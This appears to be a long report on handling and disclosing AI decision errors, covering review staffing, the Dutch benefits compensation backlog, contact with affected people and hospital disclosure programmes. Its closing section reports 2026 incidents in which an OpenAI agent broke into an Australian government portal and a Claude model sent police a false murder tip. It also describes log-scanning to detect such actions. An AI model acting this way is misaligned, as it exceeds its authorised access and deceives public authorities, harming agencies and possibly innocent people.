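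Officials could have predicted the delay. In 2022 UHT completed about 1,170 assessments a month, and nearly 39,000 parents were waiting at the end of that year. At that pace, they would have waited up to 33 months. Extra staff helped, but new registrations offset much of the benefit, so UHT took another three years to finish almost all the assessments.

In a Tweede Kamer debate, an MP pointed out that if each of 1,900 staff had helped one parent a week, the operation would have finished within a year. In 2024, UHT completed about ten assessments per full-time employee. The comparison is unfair to the staff, because many of them prepared files, handled objections or dealt with late decisions. The government told parliament that it couldn't calculate cases per employee because several kinds of staff work on each file. A deployer that counts only the reviewer's three hours will also underestimate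 how many staff it needs.

While UHT worked through the assessments, a backlog of objections grew. Parents had filed 19,903 objections by the end of 2025, and 8,703 were still open. About 450 arrived each month and UHT closed about 460, so Little's law gives an average of roughly 19 months per objection. When a committee advises on the case, the legal limit is 12 weeks plus one six-week extension, or 18 weeks in total. At its closing rate, UHT could have met that limit only with about 1,900 or fewer objections open. The committee's part alone took 21 weeks on average, longer than the 18 weeks allowed for the whole process.

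### Missed deadlines and penalties

Under Dutch law, a parent can send UHT a formal notice that it has missed its deadline for a decision, which can lead to a penalty payment. The parent can then ask a court to set a new deadline. By the end of 2025, courts had set 17,937 new deadlines, and UHT had missed 14,083 of them (79%). UHT had also ruled on 50,524 formal notices and paid more than €59 million in penalties.

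Late decisions also create work. If an official spent two hours on each notice, the notices alone took up about 77 years of one person's productive time, which UHT could have spent on assessments.

In June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, concluded that the penalties were no longer an effective incentive. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, admitted that the system could not be scaled up enough to help so many parents on time. A district court still imposed a penalty in July, reasoning that a penalty could work alongside a realistic deadline, according to the judiciary's case digest (Rechtspraak, 2026).

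The district court's approach makes sense where an agency could decide faster but chooses not to. UHT had already increased its staff more than fivefold, and neither imposing penalties nor scrapping them would supply trained assessors. In response to a separate bill to suspend penalties in social affairs, the Dutch bar association argued that the suspension would not free up staff and that people would go to court for penalties instead (Advocatenorde, 2026).

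### The queue for further compensation

Some parents lost a home, a job or their health and can claim more than the standard compensation. A committee that calculated actual losses issued about 550 opinions in 2025, while about 9,000 parents were waiting. At that rate, the committee would need about 16 years to get through them. Palmen estimated that it would take ten to twenty more years.

The government therefore moved to two faster routes that use the same standard amounts. Parents can tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which works out a sum, or enter their losses in the ministry's online service, MijnHerstel. The online service makes an offer after about a month and SGH takes three times as long, but four in five parents choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Parents who no longer trust the government may prefer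 a slower route run by someone else. Planners who assume people will pick the quickest route may therefore assign too few staff to the slower one.

SGH's plan for 2026 called for about 120 analysts to handle 100 parents a week, one of the few published examples that link team size to caseload. At 110 productive hours per analyst a month, that allows about 30 hours per case, ten times the figure in the lender example. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many people they assign to moderation in each EU language, but headcounts without hours per case don't show whether a team is big enough.

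By September SGH was completing about 300 cases a month, and Palmen said it needed at least 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. At the planned rate, 675 cases a month would take about 187 analysts. Moinat's (2026) parliamentary question, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, cited the newspaper Trouw as reporting that some parents were waiting 180 days before SGH started on their claims.

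Palmen told parliament in October that each year of delay costs about €200 million (Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026)). If an analyst costs €100,000 a year, the 67 beyond the original plan would cost less than €7 million a year. The main obstacle is therefore probably finding and training the analysts, not paying them.

### Which cases to take first

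A deployer can triage cases, sorting them by harm and reversibility before working on them, so that it first helps the people who would lose most and could not recover it later. The Dutch operation had an emergency procedure for parents facing eviction or the seizure of their belongings, which 242 of them used. That is a tiny workload compared with nearly 70,000 registrations, so helping the most urgent cases first need not delay everyone else by much.

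In October, Dutch MPs proposed sorting parents into categories and bringing simple cases forward. Suppose a reviewer has one case that takes 20 hours and ten that take one hour each. If the long case goes first, people wait 25 working hours on average for a result. If it goes last, the average is under eight. The total work is the same, but the person with the long case waits 30 hours instead of 20. If simple cases keep arriving, that person may never reach the front of the queue, so the deployer should set a maximum wait for everyone.

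A complex case can also be more urgent than a simple one. A borrower about to lose a home may have a thousand-page file, while a typing error in a small loan application takes minutes to fix. It would be sensible to handle urgent cases first, then short ones, with a fixed time limit for the rest. Sorting 1,000 requests at ten minutes each would occupy about two of the lender's reviewers.

Quick checks can go badly wrong if staff treat them as final. About 14,800 Dutch parents, a third of all those UHT recognised as victims, failed the first check and were recognised only after a full assessment. They got that assessment because UHT treated the first "no" as provisional. As with Georgia's rule for insurers, a quick check should be enough to grant a remedy but not to refuse one.

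Standard payments speed up the work because nobody has to calculate each loss. UHT paid every recognised victim at least €30,000. The newspaper NRC reported in June that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete, and refused to redo the assessments because that would cause more delay and distress. Fixed amounts will also be too low for some people. *Over het organiseren van herstel*, an essay by the consultancy Berenschot, recommends a separate procedure for exceptional hardship, for instance with its own committee.

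Settlements saved time on objections. UHT contacted parents soon after they objected and tried to agree on a sum, and it had closed 3,281 objections this way by the end of 2025. Some of the sums may have been too low, because a parent who faces a 19-month wait may accept less.

### Rotas, shared teams and extra staff

A promise to act within two hours, like the one Meta made to Brazil's electoral court, requires someone to be available at night. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock means covering about 730 hours a month, which takes seven reviewers. An on-call rota, in which seven trained employees take turns carrying a phone, costs much less. It suits decisions that take minutes, such as suspending a faulty tool or pausing an eviction. The full review can usually wait until morning.

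Small deployers can cut waits as well as costs by sharing reviewers. If ten firms each have one reviewer who is busy 85% of the time, a complaint waits 17 working hours on average. If the ten reviewers share a queue, the average wait falls to about one hour. The gain depends on any reviewer being able to take any case. A reviewer who understands warehouse jobs may not be able to judge an engineer's case, so sharing works best among firms in the same trade.

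Contractors can add staff quickly, but this does not always speed up the work. From February to September 2025, a team from an outside company handled objections for the Dutch agency UHT. The agency found that the work went no faster, partly because of IT problems and difficulties with communication and handover, and ended the arrangement.

UHT had more success with a narrower task, sending parents their files. Staff must first black out other people's data, and a file can run to more than a thousand pages. UHT added staff, cut the number of checks, simplified the instructions and bought new software. The average time to provide a file fell from 91 days in 2025 to 45 in early 2026. Demand for files also fell as the assessments ended, so the changes don't explain all of the improvement.

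Moving staff from other departments leaves their usual work undone. The Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) found in *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) that correcting past errors takes a lot of staff at the finance ministry, which must also keep collecting taxes and paying benefits while cutting jobs. Temporary teams are also hard to keep staffed. Even after allowing for planned job cuts, about 2.2% of UHT's staff left each month in 2025. At that rate, the lender would have to replace about nine of its 33 reviewers every year.

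A surge agreement can avoid some of these delays. The lender would arrange in advance for trained people, either from another firm or from among its own former reviewers, to start at short notice. It would give them system accounts, practise the handover and have them review a few real cases each year. If the 91 people for the look-back could start work on the first day, the lender would not need the 46 extra people who make up for the month lost to training.

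## How should investigators and affected people reach each other?

Extra reviewers help only if affected people know how to contact them, or if the organisation contacts those people first. Supporters of review on request expect the organisation to send one clear notice, after which each person can decide whether to ask for a review. Supporters of system-wide investigation expect more of the organisation, because checking past cases finds people who never asked for a review. Businesses tend to prefer to wait, partly because many people ignore letters and a warning about a harmless fault can worry them needlessly.

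Cost is a good objection to some kinds of contact but not to others. Software can fill in a notice for almost nothing. But if the lender in the staffing example phoned all 20,000 people it refused each month, for ten minutes each, the calls would take 3,333 hours and need 36 full-time staff, more people than its whole review team.

Who should make contact first depends on what the organisation knows. After an ordinary loan refusal, the lender has no particular reason to think it made an error, so a notice and an easy way to reply are enough. Once it has confirmed a fault, it knows something the borrowers can't find out for themselves, so it should write to them without waiting for them to get in touch.

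The law covers ordinary refusals better than confirmed faults. Colorado requires an explanation after an adverse outcome, and from December 2027 Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Neither provision requires an employer to write to everyone affected by a fault. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about serious data breaches, but it defines a breach as a failure of security, so a tool that misreads dates doesn't qualify.

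### From notice to an outside body

Contact starts with a notice telling people that AI played a part in the decision. The notice should arrive with the decision and link to the request form, because a sentence in a privacy policy about automated tools won't prompt a rejected applicant to check anything.

The contact point has to work for people who can't log in. The guesthouse owner never signed up with the company behind the booking agent, and someone whose account has been stolen can't use it to report the theft. A public web form, a phone number and a postal address would help both. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer a contact point that does not rely solely on automated tools, but only to people who use the service. Agents could also include their operator's contact details in every booking, since the guesthouse owner may not know that software made the booking.

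An acknowledgement with a case number proves when the complaint arrived, in case the organisation later disputes the deadline. It also lets the applicant send her contract a week later without opening a second case. Software can send the acknowledgement within seconds, and the message should include the date by which she will get an answer. Ranking Digital Rights, which assesses technology companies' policies, uses *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals* to check whether companies publish a timeframe.

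Giving each case a named contact person prevents it from passing between departments with nobody responsible for it. *Patient and Family Involvement in Serious Incident Investigations*, a review of hospital research, describes a similar role in which a liaison contacts the family, gathers information and arranges a meeting. These programmes focused more on the first conversation than on what came afterwards, when investigators in a long case are most likely to lose touch with people. The contact person may also fall ill or leave, so colleagues need access to their messages.

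The applicant must be able to add evidence, or the reviewer may see only the record that contains the error. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) mentions Lance Brown Eyes, who had a good idea why Facebook had suspended his account, because the company had a "real name" policy. The applicant, by contrast, could not have guessed that a tool had swapped her dates, so a good form would show her the recorded months and dates next to the box where she writes her objection.

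The box should accept any text. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) examined how people write appeals and found objections to the goal of moderation, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency, as well as to the particular decision. A menu of five preset reasons would lose most of this. A reviewer may be unable to act on a complaint that the system is inconsistent, but an investigation team could use it.

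Progress updates stop people from assuming that the organisation has forgotten them. They also save staff from answering calls asking for news. If half the people in the lender's 1,500 open cases phoned once a month for ten minutes each, the calls would take 125 hours, which exceeds a reviewer's productive hours for the month. An update should state what has happened since the last one and when the next will come, even if the investigators have found nothing new.

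The answer to an objection needs to give reasons so that the person can tell whether the reviewer understood it. In a comment published by Contestability on the Colorado rules, Kerry Thornhill also asks for a record, made during the review, of what the reviewer considered, which would make it harder for an employer to invent reasons afterwards.

The answer should also name a body outside the organisation, give its deadline and cost, and say whether its decisions are binding. Otherwise, a wrong refusal is final for anyone who doesn't know where else to go. Carolina Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* found worrying gaps in the automated appeals that activists, sex educators and others used to try to recover their content or accounts. For them, a second appeal through the same system would be a poor substitute for an outside body.

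### Disability, language and representatives

Organisations should offer both a written and a spoken route, with the same deadlines, because a blind applicant can't use a form that her screen reader can't read, and a phone line is no help to someone who is deaf. They should ask people once how they prefer to communicate. The route also shouldn't depend on the technology that may have caused the error. If a video-interview tool marked an applicant down because it couldn't transcribe his impaired speech, a phone line with voice recognition probably won't recognise his speech either. Some people need longer to reply because of a disability or illness, so the organisation should be able to extend their deadline without extending its own.

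The notice should be in the language the organisation normally uses with the person, and include a line in other common languages about how to get a translation. Machine translation can produce a cheap first version, but someone should check the decision, the deadline and every date, because a translation that turned 09/02 into 2 September would repeat the original fault.

Many people would rather have a relative, a union or an adviser handle the complaint. The Digital Services Act lets users appoint a non-profit organisation to act for them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives hospital staff a checklist to use before they tell a patient about harm, which includes considering whether a family member or other representative should be present.

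An employer could accept a short signed authorisation and then write to both the affected person and their representative. Employers should check more carefully before handing over documents, as should platforms before restoring an account, because a thief could pose as a representative. Staff should also ask the affected person privately whether they want the representative involved. An asylum applicant, for example, may not want a relative to read the interview transcript.

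### Passing a case between deployer and provider

If the employer tells the applicant to ask the vendor, and the vendor replies that it deals only with its customers, she has nobody left to ask. Whichever company hears from her first should keep the case until the other confirms that it has taken over. In cases like hers, the employer should remain her contact throughout, because it made the decision and can reverse it.

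The employer would send the vendor the case number, the CV, the record that the tool extracted and the software version, and ask why the record shows four months. It could usually remove the applicant's name. The review doesn't have to wait for a reply.

When the vendor finds the fault first, it should tell every customer which versions had the fault and how to identify the affected records, because only the employers know how to contact their applicants. On a smaller scale, Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects someone's data to tell those it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Those recipients would learn the corrected figure of fourteen months, but not the reason for the error.

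The guesthouse owner needs a different arrangement, because the agent's user is a private individual with no complaints department. The company that runs the agent should answer her itself, since it is likely to hold the activity log.

### A model answer to the rejected applicant

Suppose the employer in Denver rejected the applicant on 1 March and plans interviews for 20 March. After the review, it could write:

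> **Case R-2041, 12 March**
>
> We were wrong to reject your application on 1 March, and we are sorry. We would like to interview you on 20 March.
>
> The job requires twelve months of relevant experience. You have fourteen, but our screening software recorded four. It appears to have read 09/02/2024 as 2 September instead of 9 February, and to have made the same mistake with your end date.
>
> I read your CV, your contract and your explanation. I took no part in the first decision and did not use AI for this review.
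>
> We have asked the software's supplier to find the cause, and we are checking other applications. I will write by 9 April to tell you what we have found. Your interview does not depend on this.
>
> If you need another date, an interpreter or an adjustment for a disability, or if anything here is wrong, please call or email me using the details below. You can also complain to the Colorado attorney general, who enforces the state's law on automated decisions.
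>
> Daniel Ortiz, Recruitment

The letter starts with the result and the interview date because she could still lose the interview. "We were wrong" shows her that she did not cause the error, which a phrase such as "after further consideration" would leave unclear.

The three figures let her check the reasoning, and writing the months as words avoids another mix-up. "Appears" is accurate because the supplier has not yet confirmed the cause. Ortiz lists the documents so that she would notice if her contract were missing, and mentions the first decision to show that the review was independent.

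The paragraph about the supplier separates her remedy from the investigation. A promise to look into the fault would be easy to forget without a date for the next letter. Ortiz doesn't say how many other people the fault affected, because the employer doesn't know yet.

The last paragraph gives her a way to report mistakes in the correction. Going to the attorney general is a weak next step for a single applicant, but she should still know she can. If the review had gone against her, the letter would need the same figures and list of documents, plus the reason her evidence was not enough.

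### What people value in an appeal

Supporters of human review argue that people want a hearing for its own sake as well as for the errors it corrects. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this claim with 1,919 American job seekers. Each saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose the one they would rather face from each pair. The researchers randomly varied six features of the systems to estimate how much each feature changed the chance of a system being chosen.

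| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 percentage points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 points |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
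| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

People valued re-review about as much when the system's error rate was 30% as when it was 10%, and any difference was probably smaller than three points. If they wanted re-review only to correct errors, they should have valued it more at the higher rate. The result fits the argument from dignity, but Wang and colleagues offer two other explanations. People may doubt that an appeal would work at a company whose system errs so often, or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests.

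Preferences are a poor guide to which arrangements find errors. When a human decides only among applicants who pass the AI screen, nobody reads the rejected CVs, so this arrangement would not have helped the invented applicant. Job seekers still liked it almost as much as having a human decide every case.

In a 2020 experiment, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios compared several forms of appeal against content moderation with having no appeal. No form of appeal made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

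Both results could be true. Wang's job seekers chose between systems that had not yet judged them, and the appeals they were offered took no time or effort. The other experiment was about how people experience contesting a decision that has already gone against them. People may want a right of appeal in advance but find that using one does little to make an unfavorable decision feel better.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people also prefer human reviewers because they expect humans to be easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. If people prefer human reviewers because they expect to influence them, a fair reviewer who listens but still refuses their request may disappoint them.

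An organisation therefore shouldn't judge its complaints route by satisfaction scores alone, because a case number stops a complaint from getting lost even though it may not make anyone feel better about a rejection.

### What organisations do after reported incidents

Public records suggest that organisations make statements much more often than they compensate people. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, classified the responses to 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. The most common response, in 541 cases (51%), was communication from the party responsible for the harm.

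That figure counts public statements of any kind, including denials and justifications, so it doesn't show how many organisations informed the people they harmed. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash, for example, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. A statement to a newspaper may also never reach the person harmed.

Only 15% of the incidents led to a remedy, and that category includes fines and dismissals, which punish someone without repaying the victim. The study recorded compensation in 65 cases, or 6%. People harmed by a system they did not use, like the guesthouse owner, went to court in only 27 cases and occasionally joined a public outcry, but the study recorded no other action by them.

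Popchanovska and colleagues classified responses in 6,893 of their 9,705 entries. Of the roughly 24,000 labels they applied, only 288, or 1.2%, were for denial or avoidance. That label requires an explicit public refusal or a source that explicitly reports avoidance, so it would usually miss organisations that stayed silent, and the low count doesn't show that organisations rarely avoid responsibility.

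Their method also misses late responses, because each entry uses only the first article linked to the incident. A refund paid a year later would probably not appear. They did not remove incidents that appeared in more than one of their three collections. One of those collections was AIAAIC, so the two studies are not independent.

Both teams used language models for most of the classification. In Xiao's study, the model agreed with human coders on 87% of actions and 79% of the parties who took them. In a check of Popchanovska's data, 87% of the extracted statements were faithful to the article.

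The larger problem is that both datasets miss cases the press never reports. Neither would include an employer that quietly wrote to a hundred wrongly rejected applicants and interviewed them all, or one that found the same fault and told nobody. The true share of AI errors that lead to a remedy could therefore be higher or lower than 15%.

### What hospitals tell patients after an error

An employer's lawyer might want to delete "we were wrong" from the model answer, in case the applicant uses it in court. Hospitals had the same worry about admitting medical errors, but some have tried it anyway. In a communication-and-resolution programme, staff tell the patient about the harm without waiting for a complaint. The hospital then investigates, explains what happened and, if it was at fault, apologises and offers compensation.

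In the process described in AHRQ's *Implementation Guide for the CANDOR Process*, staff first speak to the patient or family within 60 minutes of the event. They usually give the full explanation after the investigation, which takes 30 to 45 days. AHRQ's training material, *Module 5*, calls disclosure "a process and not an isolated event". Staff can't explain the cause in the first conversation, but the family doesn't have to wait a month to learn that someone is investigating it.

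*A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure* cites a survey of 1,500 American health-plan members in which 98.8% said they wanted to hear about a medical error as soon as staff discovered it.

The University of Michigan's health system has disclosed errors and offered compensation since 2001. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation* (2010) compares claims before and after the programme began, using records from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. Malpractice claims were also falling across Michigan in the later years, so the programme may not be the only cause of these reductions.

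Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs*, addressed this problem by comparing four Massachusetts hospitals that had a programme with similar hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four and worsened at none. Other outcomes, including the time to resolve claims, did not change significantly, so the study did not reproduce Michigan's faster resolution.

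AHRQ's patient safety site, PSNet, called this the most robust analysis to date because earlier studies had no control group. But *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims* (LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz, 2023) argued that the analysis contained three serious statistical flaws. Four of the original researchers replied that they had not intended a causal analysis, and the critics welcomed this clarification in *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023).

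LeCraw has also published evidence in favour of these programmes. In an earlier study of a Tennessee health system, LeCraw and other colleagues found that new claims fell by about two-thirds and that an apology alone resolved 43% of cases in which an error had injured a patient, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. That study had only a before-and-after comparison. A wider review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, found five studies of such programmes. Three reported fewer claims, lower costs and faster handling, and one had mixed results on all three measures.

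There is fairly good evidence that speaking first doesn't lead to a large increase in lawsuits, but weaker evidence that it prevents them or resolves them faster. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, found that only 5% of the events in the programme led to claims or lawsuits, and that 91% did not qualify for compensation. The study covered 989 events, and the median payment was $75,000, compared with about $225,000 for patients nationwide who won malpractice lawsuits (Stanford Medicine, *In patient injury cases, offering apology does not lead to lawsuit increase*, 2017). That comparison makes the programme look better than it should, because patients who win in court probably have more serious injuries on average.

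Even among hospitals, results depend on how well staff run the programme. Benjamin and Gallagher write that few organisations have made the process reliable (*Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, 2026). The UK and the Australian state of Victoria both have a legal duty of candour. Researchers found that Victoria's duty made programmes more reliable but was hard to apply to complex cases. Benjamin and Gallagher warn that a legal duty can also reduce disclosure to a formality.

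The hospital results may not carry over to AI errors. A hospital usually knows which patient it harmed and can talk to her in person, whereas an employer may have to search thousands of applications to find the people it needs to write to. Michigan's health system employed its own doctors and had its own insurance company, so it could admit fault and pay without negotiating with anyone. An employer and a software vendor may each blame the other, and the vendor's contract may restrict what the employer can reveal.

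Organisations that use AI also have different legal incentives from hospitals. Patients could already sue hospitals for large sums, so an early offer could help both sides avoid a trial. Many people harmed by an AI decision would never discover the error unless they were told, and Colorado's law gives them no new right to sue. Disclosure might therefore increase claims against organisations that had faced few before. Admitting that software was faulty could also support a class action by everyone it affected, while most medical errors harm one patient. Some American states prevent hospital apologies from being used in court, and legislators could extend that protection to AI errors as long as people could still sue over the error itself.

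Employers could test disclosure during a look-back. An employer that can write to only a few hundred people a week could contact people with similar cases in random order and compare those it has contacted with those still waiting. Over a few weeks, this would show how many people reply, accept an interview and hire a lawyer, without making anyone wait longer than the backlog already requires.

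## How OpenAI and Anthropic told outsiders about their models' errors in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted without permission on public bodies' websites. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, and an Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Both incidents happened during the companies' internal work. The public bodies had no part in that work and noticed nothing wrong, so they depended on the companies to find and report the errors.

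### From the Medicare portal to the prime minister's office

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency published totals for health spending and drug subsidies on an online portal. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

In November, at a senator's request, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) compiled a timeline from these messages, which is the table's main source. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian, is the source for the contacts with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and with OpenAI on 22 September.

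| Date (eastern Australia) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff first see the email | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff start checking the reported weakness | 87 |
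| 15 September | Staff confirm it, and the agency tells the Signals Directorate | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

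The prime minister's office heard about the breach after 92 days, and OpenAI accounted for 83 of them. The company took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to report it. It found the breach while reviewing old test and training runs, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

OpenAI sent the five-paragraph email to an address where the public can report security weaknesses. Albanese called this way of notifying the government "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The choice of address is easier to defend than the delay, because a researcher who found a flaw in the portal would have used the same address, and the agency's cybersecurity team did read the email.

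The bigger problem was that the email called the matter a "security vulnerability". On 14 September, the agency's head of information security told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". The distinction matters because a break-in concerns investigators and ministers as well as the technicians who would repair an unexploited weakness. The email did mention that the model had read internal files, and that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to personal information. A reader who got that far could have recognised a break-in, but the heading and opening of such a message should make it obvious.

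The government then caused further delay. Staff checked the inbox once a day, so the email went unread for almost 36 hours, and they didn't start testing the weakness until after the weekend. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but the email hadn't been sent there.

OpenAI offered a briefing in its first email, but the agency waited 12 days to ask for details. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September. With an earlier phone call, they might have known more than a week sooner.

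Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27pm on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The model falsely claimed to have seen someone matching a description near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

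Investigators did not act on the tip. The police say their system flagged it as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets tips or the homicide investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), citing a local television station, reports instead that the tip entered police records and its notification email went to spam.

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that the tip asked the police to get in touch but gave no name or contact details. A detective who had read it would have had no obvious way to trace it to Anthropic and might have wasted time looking for a witness who did not exist. At worst, the false sighting could have drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

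On 28 September, Anthropic found in its test logs a fake murder tip that its AI model had sent to Philadelphia police. It told the police on 7 October. Anthropic and the police met the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). On 9 October, the police issued a statement and Anthropic published a report on this and other incidents.

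Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved. Anthropic says that names could expose weaknesses in their systems and that the organisations asked not to be named. It also says it notified each affected government agency. The police disclosed who received the false tip but not which murder it concerned, so families with an unsolved case can't tell from these statements whether the tip was about their relative.

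Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal. The police agreed that their safeguards had limited the effect of the tip, but said this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a witness. The police's argument is stronger, since the tip did little harm only because a spam filter outside Anthropic's control happened to catch it.

### Where the time went

The two public bodies waited almost equally long to hear from the companies, but for different reasons.

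| | OpenAI and Services Australia | Anthropic and the Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Model's action to discovery | up to 54 days | 72 days |
| Discovery to notice | at least 29 days | 9 days |
| **Model's action to notice** | **83 days** | **81 days** |
| Notice to first reading | about 36 hours | same day |
| Notice to a briefing or meeting | 12 days | 1 day |
| Notice to public disclosure | 14 days | 2 days |

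The longest delay in both cases was the time it took the company to discover what its own model had done. The companies are mostly responsible for that delay because they ran the models and kept the logs. The police had little chance of detecting the problem, since an anonymous tip from a model looks much like one from a person.

Services Australia had a better chance of detecting the breach, because the agent had entered its systems. The government's inquiry is examining why security agencies missed it. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

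Anthropic did much better than OpenAI once it had found the error. Its notice led to a meeting the next day, so the notice evidently reached someone who could act. But Anthropic's case was easier to explain, because the police needed to know about one form and did not have to examine a server.

### The companies' reasons for the delays

Both companies point to the volume of records they have to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. After an earlier search missed one such case, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a task. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. At one minute each, human review of those would have taken about 153,000 hours, or 116 years for one person working 110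 productive hours a month.

By early October, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and says the review costs more than US$500,000 a day.

These numbers are why the companies use AI to search their logs, but a large search can still miss things. Anthropic's earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. The company learned only in August that it had overlooked some transcripts, when it was gathering records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. That the company found this gap while preparing evidence for an outsider gives some support to people who want external investigators.

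On 9 September, Anthropic reported that the larger scan had found no further cases as serious as those four. It discovered the false tip 19 days later. The scan was meant to find unauthorised access, which a model doesn't need to submit a public form, so searching more transcripts in this way does little to uncover errors like this one.

The volume of old logs is also a reason to check for errors while a test is running. When a model submits a form to an outside website, software could immediately record the address and the text. Staff could then review the submissions daily, or the software could hold each one until someone approved it. This would slow some tests, but a company that lets a model act on randomly chosen websites should expect to do some checking.

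OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach before contacting those affected, a delay that log volume can't explain. Kwon told the hearing that the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" first. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and Kwon conceded that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

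Companies have some reason to check before warning anyone. A mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time, and an agency that gets too many will stop taking them seriously. Anthropic found just four serious incidents from 9.2 million flagged transcripts, so a company can't send a notice every time its software flags something.

OpenAI was well past that stage by 12 August, when its security team had documented the incident. Services Australia also still had to do its own checks despite the extra month of investigation, and these took until 15 September. Meanwhile, the portal still had the weakness, which someone malicious could have found. An early warning would have let Services Australia close the portal while OpenAI worked out exactly what the agent had read.

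A complete account can also take a long time. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reported on OpenAI's findings in late September. By the hearing a week later, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and its review was still under way.

Anthropic's nine-day delay is harder to judge. The text of the tip was in the log, so Anthropic could have sent it to the police on the first day while it searched for similar cases. It may have wanted to search first, and it did find other cases, including 20 incomplete visa applications that its agents had submitted to the US State Department. The police called the combined delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

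### What changed afterwards

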